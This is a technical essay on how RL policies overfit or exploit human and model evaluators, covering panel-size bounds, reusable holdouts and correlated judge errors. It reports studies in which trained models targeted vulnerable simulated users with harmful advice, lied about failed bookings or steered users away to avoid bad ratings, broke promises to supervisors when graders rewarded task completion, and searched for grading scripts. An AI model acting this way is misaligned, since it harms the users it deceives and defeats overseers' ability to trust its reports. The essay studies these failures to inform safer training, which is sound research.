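Fixed panels and fresh draws differ in how much information the policy can have about its evaluators when it answers. A large enough random panel will score an answer fairly if the policy had no information about the members. But if the policy sees the panel first and chooses its answer to suit it, the same panel may badly overrate that answer, even if the developer drew the members at random a moment earlier. The policy can gain a similar advantage by learning from a panel's past scores or by changing the pool the developer draws from.

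### Answering before or after the draw

Suppose the policy commits to one answer, and the developer then draws n evaluators at random, each of whom gives it a score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the panel's mean score differs from the population's by more than ε is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

A panel of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) evaluators keeps this probability at or below δ. About 1,060 evaluators are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 99% probability, however large the population is.

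Now let the policy see the panel before it picks from a set Y of possible answers. The bound still holds for each answer taken alone, but the policy can search for one that this panel happens to overrate. A union bound deals with the search: the probability that the panel misjudges at least one answer is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, a panel is therefore accurate for every answer in Y at once if

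n ≥ ln(2|Y|/δ) / (2ε²).

Because of the logarithm, the required panel size grows far more slowly than the number of possible answers. If a developer generates 64 answers and publishes the one the panel likes best, about 1,900 evaluators are enough. For 2^100 possible answers, the developer needs about 14,900. But a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens can write more than 2^100 different six-token texts. For all 500-token texts, the formula gives about 1.2 million evaluators. Smaller panels may be enough in practice, because the union bound ignores that evaluators give similar scores to similar texts.

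Small panels offer little protection against a policy that sees them before it answers. In the earlier example, an honest answer earns 0.70, and each of ten tricks relies on a different flaw found in 30% of the population. If the policy sees each new panel of five, it can use whichever trick suits those five people, and it will have a winning trick for 83% of panels. Its answers then average about 0.79 from the panels but would average about 0.60 from the whole population. Redrawing the panel for every answer doesn't help, because the policy adapts to each draw.

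Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied the effect of seeing the test in advance, using computer programs instead of written answers. Three language models wrote programs for graphics chips and revised them after feedback on their speed in several configurations. A search loop kept each new version only if it was faster. Gallego then measured the final program in a held-out configuration that the search had not used. The instructions for three tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote special code for it.

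Gallego then reran those three tasks with and without the disclosure. All four cases of special code disappeared when the instructions no longer named the configuration. In the held-out configuration, one program written with the disclosure had run 2.31 times as fast as the starting program, while its counterpart written without it ran 0.68 times as fast. But the overall share of programs that passed the held-out test stayed about the same. Seeing the test helped only where the held-out configuration required different calculations from those the models had practised on. By analogy, a policy gains most from seeing its evaluators when they reward something that other evaluators don't.

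A policy may also work out from a conversation who is judging it, even if nobody tells it.

### What a reused panel gives away

A policy that never sees a panel of evaluators can still learn the panel's quirks from the scores it gives. Suppose an answer involves 100 wording choices, each between two options that the population likes equally well on average. Each evaluator has an arbitrary preference in every pair. They start from a score of 0.5, add 0.005 for each option they prefer, and subtract 0.005 for each one they don't. For each choice, the policy can submit two versions of the answer and keep the option with the higher score. After 100 comparisons, a single evaluator gives the final answer a perfect score of 1, a panel of 25 gives it about 0.58, and a panel of 14,900 gives it about 0.503, while the population's mean score is still 0.5.

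*The Ladder* (2015) describes a similar attack on machine learning competitions, where entrants can submit repeatedly and see each score. In its experiment, 4,000 of 12,000 random labels determined the public score. The attacker combined random guesses that had scored well, which raised the public score but revealed nothing about the other 8,000 labels.

Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst asks a question of a dataset and uses the result to choose the next question. Here the panel corresponds to the dataset, and each candidate answer corresponds to a question. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the first question, because later questions depend on the data through the earlier results.

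*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a counting argument to bound the damage from feedback. If all the feedback so far fits in k bits, there are at most 2^k possible feedback histories. Once the policy's random choices are fixed, each history leads to one next answer, so the policy can reach at most 2^k different answers. The formula for a visible panel then applies with |Y| = 2^k. For example, a panel of about 14,900 evaluators is enough to judge an answer that the policy chose after 100 pass-or-fail verdicts.

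A long training run would need a very large panel for this. A run the size of those by Lyu and colleagues, with 76,800 answers to score, would need a panel of about 10.6 million if the panel returned a single pass or fail for each answer. Drawing one new evaluator per answer would take 76,800 evaluators. Each verdict would be much noisier than a panel's, but training can average out that noise.

Reusing a holdout can mislead even when it contains thousands of data points. In an experiment in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, an analyst tried to predict random labels from 10,000 irrelevant variables, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout. The analyst picked the 500 variables most strongly correlated with the labels, used the holdout to drop those whose correlation was weak or changed sign, and combined the rest. The result was over 63% accurate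 on the holdout, although no method could have had a true accuracy above 50% because the labels were random.

### Reusing a panel more safely

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, which limits how much each check reveals. To apply their algorithm, Thresholdout, to evaluators, the developer would divide the evaluators into a training panel, which the policy may query freely, and a reserve panel. For each candidate answer, the algorithm would compare the two panels' mean scores.

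- If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns only the training panel's score. The policy learns that the panels roughly agree and nothing else about the reserve panel.
- If the difference is larger, the algorithm returns the reserve panel's score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

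The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a standard that limits how much replacing any one person's data can change the probability of any output. A policy that receives only such outputs can't learn much about any individual member of the reserve panel, so it can't fit its answers closely to that panel. The number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. Thresholdout is less suited to supplying the reward itself, because a policy that optimises against the training panel will keep overfitting to it and using up the budget.

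Choosing evaluators at random from a fixed pool also slows the leak of information about the pool. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) considers an analyst who asks T questions, each answered by a random subsample of w pool members and with r possible results. Using a new group for every question would require wT members. With random subsampling, the results stay representative if the pool has on the order of w√(Tr) members, so four times as many questions require a pool only twice as large.

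This qualifies the earlier point that a list of 50 personas is a panel of 50. The list still determines what training rewards, but the policy needs more verdicts to learn the list's quirks if each verdict comes from one randomly chosen persona. Blanc's theorem leaves out the constant factor, so it can't be used to calculate how many personas would be safe. It also guarantees little for a policy that learns from conversation, because it relies on each result having few possible values. A pass-or-fail verdict has two, but a simulated user's written reply has an enormous number.

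Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, restrict feedback even more. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. Their method, REUSE, tested the changes on a fixed evaluation set and reported to the model only which change, if any, it had accepted. REUSE requires stronger evidence as the number of possible feedback histories grows. It accepted only about three changes per run, which kept that number small. Three acceptances in 199 rounds allow about 660 million (2^29) histories, compared with about 2^631 if every round could have ended in any of its nine possible ways.

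With 2,000 evaluation examples, every change that REUSE accepted in 30 runs improved the program on separate data. With a simpler rule that accepted the highest-scoring change, about 19% of accepted changes failed to do so. Yet the final programs improved by nearly the same amount, 7.02 percentage points with REUSE and 7.04 with the simpler rule, so the false acceptances apparently did little lasting harm in this task. A method like REUSE could help decide which version of a policy to release, but its occasional acceptances provide too little feedback to serve as the training reward.

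More detailed feedback makes a benchmark easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language model benchmarks by randomly assigning each question to one of two models and combining the assignments that the leaderboard reported as progress. When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, the combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard reported the score on each task for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks. Similarly, a panel may be easier to exploit if the developer feeds back separate scores from each member or group instead of only the mean.

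### How much overfitting happens in practice

Ordinary developers have overfitted much less than the determined adversaries in these attacks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that developers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because developers had fitted their models to the old tests. The models also kept their ranking. Allouah and Duchi report similarly reassuring results from a study of more than a hundred competitions, though they point out that this evidence comes mainly from benchmarks with a single score.

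An automated search against a score resembles the attacks more closely. In Gallego's main experiment, 53 programs became at least 5% faster in the measured configurations, but 16 of them fell short of that gain in the held-out one. One ran more than eight times as fast as before in the measured configurations but only 0.9 times as fast in the held-out one. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test. Gallego attributes nine of the failures to code tuned to the measured configurations and judges two harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement.

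Training a policy falls between these cases. The policy receives far more scores than a human developer does, and every update depends on them, but it doesn't run an attack designed to extract the panel's quirks as efficiently as possible. Kenton and colleagues found that policies learned to exploit a single fixed judge in every setup they tried, which suggests that the reassuring record of image benchmarks is a poor guide to policy training.

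### Changing the pool

So far the population has stayed the same while the policy adapted to a sample of it. A policy can also affect who is available to evaluate it, for example by attracting some users and driving others away. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies an extreme version of this as a game. In each of n rounds, an adversary submits an element, such as a number, and a sampler decides at random whether to keep it. The adversary sees the current sample before choosing the next element, and tries to make the final sample unrepresentative of everything it submitted.

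Ben-Eliezer and Yogev define a representative sample relative to a fixed collection R of subsets. If the elements are people, one subset might be everyone over 60 and another everyone who approves of flattery. The sample is an ε-approximation if, for every subset in R, the subset's share of the sample is within ε of its share of all submitted elements.

The adversary can defeat this with repeated halving. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and always submits the midpoint of its current interval. If the sampler keeps the number, the adversary moves to the upper half of the interval, and otherwise it moves to the lower half. Suppose the sampler rejects 0.5, keeps 0.25, rejects 0.375 and keeps 0.3125. The sample is now 0.25 and 0.3125, the two smallest of the four numbers. Every new number is larger than all those in the sample and smaller than all those the sampler rejected, so the sample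 always consists of the smallest numbers submitted. Its median may therefore be far from the median of all the numbers.

This happens even though the sampler tosses a fair or suitably biased coin for every element. If the adversary had to write down all its numbers in advance, a modest sample would represent them well. Its required size would depend on the VC dimension of R, which is the size of the largest group of elements that the subsets in R can divide in every possible way. For subsets of the form "all numbers up to b", the VC dimension is 1, because they can include or exclude any single number but can't include the larger of two numbers without the smaller.

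Against an adversary that adapts, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev replace the VC dimension with ln|R|, the logarithm of the number of subsets. They prove that a sample of fixed size k, which the sampler keeps up to date by replacing random members, is an ε-approximation with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a million subsets, a sample of about 15,300 members is enough. The proof resembles the calculation for a visible panel. For any one subset chosen beforehand, adapting doesn't help the adversary on average, because the sampler's coin toss doesn't depend on which element the adversary submits. A union bound over all the subsets then adds the term ln|R|. The halving strategy defeats a small sample because the subset that exposes the failure, "all numbers up to the largest in the sample", depends on the coin tosses.

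The attack also needs elements that can take a huge number of values, about 2^1000 for a thousand rounds of halving, which is why Ben-Eliezer and Yogev consider it theoretical. A developer who describes a pool of people by age, region and a few opinions can distinguish far fewer types of people.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, showed exactly when sampling can withstand such an adversary. The answer depends on the Littlestone dimension of R, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner who sees one element at a time, guesses whether it belongs to an unknown subset in R, and is then told the right answer. Some fixed sample size works for games of any length if this dimension is finite, in which case R is called online learnable, but none does if it is infinite.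 The dimension is infinite for "all numbers up to b" on a continuous scale, because the adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval and declaring each guess wrong.

All of this can happen without malice. Alon and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that samples traffic and then sends drivers to quieter roads, which changes the traffic it is measuring. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same kind of feedback in film recommendations, where past suggestions shape the viewing data the system learns from next.

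The game is only an analogy for training a policy, and it overstates the danger in some respects. The adversary sees the whole sample and can submit any element, whereas a policy can usually only make some kinds of user more or less likely to stay, and it learns about users through their scores.

In other respects the game is too optimistic. The theorems require a sampler whose random choices don't depend on the elements. If dissatisfied users leave before they rate an answer, the sample depends on their decisions and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorems also guarantee only that the sample will resemble the pool. If a policy fills the pool with people who approve of flattery, a representative sample will approve of it too, and a larger sample won't reveal the problem. To detect it, the developer has to compare the pool with the public it is supposed to represent.

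### Committees that serve once

Algorand, a blockchain, has a related problem because an attacker may try to bribe or disable members of the committees that vote on which transactions to accept. Each account runs a private lottery, weighted by how much of the currency it holds, to find out whether it is on the committee for the next step. Nobody else can tell until the member publishes its vote with proof that it won. A new committee then takes over, so an attacker who has just identified a member is too late to affect that vote.

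A developer can copy this order of events by drawing evaluators only after the policy has answered, as in the calculation that gave 1,060 evaluators, and by hiding their identities and using each of them once. But Algorand also assumes that honest users hold more than two-thirds of the currency, and replacing committees would not protect it if most people in the lottery were corrupt. Replacing evaluators has a similar limit because new panels come from the same population, so a policy can learn from past panels which errors the next one is likely to make.

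## What happens if the policy can tell who is judging?

Drawing evaluators after the policy has answered keeps their identity secret only if the input doesn't reveal it. Often it does, because the person who asks a chatbot for help also rates the answer. The request may show that person's opinions, mood and gullibility. The policy can then learn a different answer for each kind of evaluator it can distinguish, instead of one answer that suits the whole population.

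### A separate goal for each kind of evaluator

Write c for the cue in the input. The average objective becomes a sum over the possible cues:

J = Σ P(c) · E[r_e(x, y) | c].

Because the policy can give a different answer for each cue c, it maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. A representative sample gets the weights P(c) right, but the weights only determine how often the policy trains on each cue, not which answer is best for it.

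In the earlier example, the honest answer earns 0.7, while the trick earns 1 from the flawed fraction q of evaluators and 0.4 from the others. With a perfect cue, the policy can use the trick on flawed evaluators only, which earns

0.7 + 0.3q.

At q = 0.02 this is 0.706, slightly above the reward for honesty, while using the trick on everyone would give 0.412. The 0.006 gain comes entirely from conversations with flawed evaluators, where the trick raises the reward by 0.3. In a run with 9,600 prompts, about 192 would come from flawed evaluators. The evaluators behind the other 9,408 would never see the trick and so never mark it down, which means nothing in those conversations would discourage the policy from exploiting the flawed evaluators.

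Real cues are less reliable. Suppose the cue appears with 90% of flawed evaluators and also with a fraction f of the others. The trick gains 0.3 when the cue is right and loses 0.3 when it is wrong, so using it helps only if more than half of the evaluators who show the cue are flawed. At q = 0.3, this means the false-alarm rate f must be below about 39%. At q = 0.02, it must be below 1.8%. Targeting a small minority therefore requires a cue with few false alarms, unless the trick loses little with the other evaluators. If they approved the trick with probability 0.65, using it would still help at q = 0.02 with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

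### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues first showed this kind of targeting in language models trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They updated it with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, without needing pairs to compare. In each iteration, simulated users talked to the latest policy and gave some conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers used KTO to train a new policy on those labels. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

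In the therapy-talk setting, a user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and the policy writes a single reply. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then predicts how the user would rate it. Williams and colleagues first made every user "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. The policy's earlier training had not rewarded encouraging violence, theft or drug use, and KTO relied on random variation in the replies to find this behavior. The policy still learned it within a few iterations.

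They then made most users non-gameable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, implying that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the gameable share shrank.

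The backgrounds gave the policy a sharp cue, which the calculation above suggests it needs when its targets are so rare. Real users seldom come with a description of how gullible they are. Williams and colleagues report that targeting still emerged when the backgrounds did not call gameable users gullible, so the policy could use other differences between the groups. But a language model wrote both groups to specification, and they may have been easier to tell apart than real users are. The experiment shows that a policy given ordinary training will use a good cue against a tiny minority, but it remains open how often real conversations contain such a cue.

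### Why tests and filters missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained policies on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Even policies trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Benchmark questions don't contain the cue, so they don't bring out the behaviour. Testing on a random sample of users would be only a little better, because at that 2% rate a sample of 50 would include no gameable users 36% of the time.

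Williams and colleagues added safety examples from two public datasets of good and bad replies, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk but improved the benchmark scores, so the policy looked safer than it was. A likely reason is that the examples taught good behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the policy already behaved well.

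They also used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the flagrantly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to produce them from borderline ones that had passed.

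In another setting, the policy had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. Without the filter, the policy learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Users would soon discover a missing ticket, but they might never suspect that the advice about the weather was a way to avoid a bad rating.

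Reading the policy's reasoning didn't settle the matter either. Williams and colleagues asked a policy trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The policy nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded the scratchpad. They recommend inspecting outputs on the training conversations, where the cues are present. A language model could spot overt harm in these outputs but often missed subtler steering. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

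### Policies that track the grader

The therapy-talk policy may have learned nothing more general than a habit of agreeing with users who seem dependent. Training can strengthen such habits without rewarding them directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for the change in any trait over one update. If s(x, y) measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω(x, y) is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, the average level T of the trait changes by

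ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait becomes more common if training, on the whole, makes answers that show it more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

One experiment tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying the user had spread during training because it produced correct answers often enough. The suggestion is a cue about the answer, not the judge, but the same formula applies to a habit of catering to a recognisable evaluator.

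More worryingly, a policy may learn to work out what each evaluator wants and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores it) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

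To test whether a model follows its grader or its users, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed about their preferences. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a described behaviour. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model was following the grader over the users. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the test.

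The method worked on models with known loyalties. When Højmark and colleagues swapped the preferences of grader and user, a model they had trained to please graders changed how often it used one coding style by 81 percentage points. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones, though the growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against company leadership.

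Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

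The late version's good behaviour depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. It already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done.

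Such training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The effect also varies in strength among models that exploit their graders. Højmark and colleagues took two models that others had trained to cheat on tests and compared each with its unmodified original. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

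Some policies may change their behavior simply because a grader is present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. This model cheated freely on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on ethical tests unrelated to grading. It also misbehaved on those tests when the researchers stated in the prompt that it would be graded and put a visible grader in the environment.

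### Could varied evaluators teach a policy to read its judge?

If a policy can learn to track graders in general, variety among evaluators could have the unwelcome side effect of encouraging it to reason about reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, gives a mathematical model of how variety among tasks can do this. The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. If reasoning about reward carries over better, adding more kinds of task favours it, because it gains from practice on all of them. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to take over.

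Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments about such changes.

*Physics of RL* makes its argument about varied tasks. The reasoning extends easily to varied evaluators, although this is an inference that none of these studies tests. Suppose a run has 9,600 prompts and the policy can see the evaluators' personas. With two personas, the policy sees each one 4,800 times and can learn a separate set of tricks for each. With 200, it sees each one only 48 times. In both cases, it gets 9,600 rounds of practice at the general skill of reading a persona and guessing what would please it. Adding evaluators would therefore make memorised tricks less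 useful and the general skill relatively more useful. The policy could then use that skill on evaluators it had not seen in training, including held-out ones.

More variety would not necessarily correct this. Developers usually deal with a bad shortcut by adding training cases where it fails. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy that correctly predicts what each grader wants succeeds in the new cases too, so training has nothing to penalise.

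There are also reasons to doubt the inference. *Physics of RL* unrealistically assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for the reward-seeking approach, and nobody has fitted its model to a real training run. One reader objected that reasoning about reward may be useless without task-specific skill, in which case a policy would do better to spend its effort on that skill. Another suggested that narrower motives may lead a policy to good strategies faster than thinking about reward does.

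The danger also depends on whether the input contains cues about the evaluator. Without them, even a policy skilled at inferring who is judging and what they like can do no better than guess what most of the population will approve, which is what the average objective rewards anyway. Sampling fresh evaluators could therefore have opposite effects on this skill, depending on whether the policy can see their personas.

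Being able to tell who is judging isn't bad in itself. In the charity example, the best policy asked a few questions to find out what kind of person it was talking to, as a good tutor would. The harm comes when the policy uses what it learns to exploit a person's weaknesses instead of meeting their needs, and a higher success rate could come from either.

Atla, a company that builds LLM judges, has outlined a possible test of whether a policy adapts to its judge. The policy would answer the same questions after receiving correct information about which model was judging it, false information, or none. If it scored better with correct information than with false, it must be adapting to the judge. Atla also suggests asking the policy to name its judge and comparing its accuracy with chance. The outline gives no results. To test the inference about variety, a developer could train some policies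 with a few visible judges and others with many, then run Atla's comparison with judges that neither group had encountered in training.

### Hiding the evaluator

The direct remedy is to remove the cue. In the example, if the policy can't tell which evaluators are flawed, the trick earns 0.412 at q = 0.02, much less than honesty. Williams and colleagues make the same point about paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on average across all of them. The paper notes an exception for annotators who chat with the model, since the conversation reveals something about them.

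Deleting names, profiles and past conversations removes the most obvious cues, but the request itself can reveal just as much. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked about politics, and the policy learned to infer their views from the wording of the question and agree with them. Writing style can even identify an individual. A journalist at Understanding AI gave 143 words of a colleague's new article to a version of Llama 3.1, and the model named the author. The model had presumably seen his other writing in training, which would not be true of most users, but a policy only has to recognise the type of person.

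A policy can also learn about automated graders from data or scripts it comes across. Højmark and colleagues show a late version of o3 being asked for an odd number while also seeing stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. On some tests, versions of o3 also opened or searched for grading scripts in up to a third of attempts. A developer can keep such scripts out of the policy's reach. Matching judges to topics gives the policy a subtler clue. If one judge handles all the medical questions, the policy can identify that judge from the topic.

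A stricter approach makes the leaks harmless. The developer needs the choice of evaluator to be independent of the input,

P(e | x) = P(e),

so that nothing in the request helps to predict who will score the answer. This fails whenever the person who wrote the request also scores it, however carefully the developer deletes names. It holds if a randomly drawn stranger scores the answer instead. The policy may still recognise a gullible user from the request, but flattering that user earns nothing unless strangers approve of it too.

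Hiding who is judging from the policy also prevents personalisation. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, and that users approve an answer with probability 0.9 if it suits them and 0.5 if it doesn't. A policy that can't tell the two groups apart does best by always being brief, which gives an average approval of 0.74, while one that can tell them apart reaches 0.90. Knowing the user therefore raises average approval by 0.16 for this harmless purpose, compared with 0.006 for exploiting a flawed 2%. A developer who looked only at average approval would never hide who is judging, because serious harm to a few people barely changes that average.

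Williams and colleagues argue that personalisation and targeting can become indistinguishable. A chatbot that remembers its users could learn from one person's ratings to behave harmfully with that person alone. This would work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, but it could arise without anyone planting it. They expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate add-on for each user. They did not measure how much usefulness a policy loses when the developer hides users' identities from it.

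Developers could keep some of the benefit by separating what users want from who they are. For example, a developer could show the policy a user's request and stated preference for short answers, but withhold the user's history and character. A randomly drawn scorer would see the same preference and judge whether the answer meets it. The policy would then be rewarded for being brief with people who ask for brevity, but not for learning who is easily led. This misses preferences that people can't put into words. It also discards the user's knowledge of whether the advice helped, which the scorer doesn't have.

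## What if the evaluators share the same flaws?

If a randomly chosen evaluator scores each answer and the policy has no information about who it is, the policy's expected reward depends on the population's average verdict. That helps only if the average verdict is sound. In the earlier example of an honest answer and a trick, the trick wins once more than half of the evaluators have the flaw. Sampling a new evaluator each time then trains the policy to use the trick, and larger panels make the trick win more often. If 70% of the population has the flaw, the trick has a 70% chance of winning with one random evaluator and a 97% chance with a random panel of 21.

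### Many personas, one model

Drawing personas at random doesn't help if the flaw belongs to the model that plays them. Suppose 30% of language models accept a certain trick whatever persona they play. If a developer picks one model at random and prompts it with 200 personas, there is a 30% chance that all 200 evaluators accept the trick, the same as with a single evaluator.

Personas change a model's answers, but only up to a point. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that giving models a persona greatly increased the variety of their opinions, but that about 60 more words of demographic detail added almost nothing. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how much answers still vary after accounting for 31 personal attributes. Simulated respondents showed about a third of the remaining human variation with Gemini, and less than a fifth with GPT-5-mini. Simulated people who share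 all 31 attributes tend to agree more than real people do, because real people still differ in their histories and moods. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models played a coordination game using 50 personas copied from real participants. When the game called for divergent answers, the models' answers still diverged much less than people's.

These studies measured opinions and choices, not mistakes in judging. The problem could be worse for mistakes, because a persona may change an evaluator's preference for short answers without changing whether the underlying model detects an arithmetic error.

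### What a panel is worth

Using several models helps to the extent that they make different errors. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The panel's mean error has a variance equal to the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

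The mean of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 therefore provide as much information as 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of these judges, however large, never provides more information than two independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) derives the same limit and uses it to justify panels of only three.

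Repeated votes from one model are also correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of juries in which one model votes several times. Treating the votes as independent gave a median error of 7.8 percentage points on one test set and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlation cut the errors to 0.8 and 0.4.

The effective panel size measures noise, meaning errors that are too high on some answers and too low on others. It leaves out any bias b that every judge adds to every score. The panel's expected squared error is

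b² + σ²/m,

and adding judges shrinks only the second term. With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the squared error is 0.13 for one judge and 0.05 for nine independent ones, but it can never fall below 0.04. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, saw a similar contrast when they trained a model to combine ten judges' scores so as to match simulated raters. With random errors in 30% of the raters, the combined score still explained over half of the variation in ratings. Consistent biases did more damage, especially a habit of avoiding extreme scores.

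Correlated errors can change how answers rank, unlike a bias that applies equally to every answer. They do particular harm in training, which rewards the policy for answers that the judges overrate. Suppose the policy picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers, and each judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. One judge will overrate the winner by about 0.25 on average. Averaging nine independent judges reduces this to 0.08, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.19. Averaging over an unlimited number of new judges would still leave 0.18, because they would all share part of the error.

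### How much models' errors overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. This happened more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

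Any judge that works without an answer key tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that nine judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A policy from the same family as its judge may therefore start training already prone to wrong answers that the judge accepts.

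In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges had to say whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

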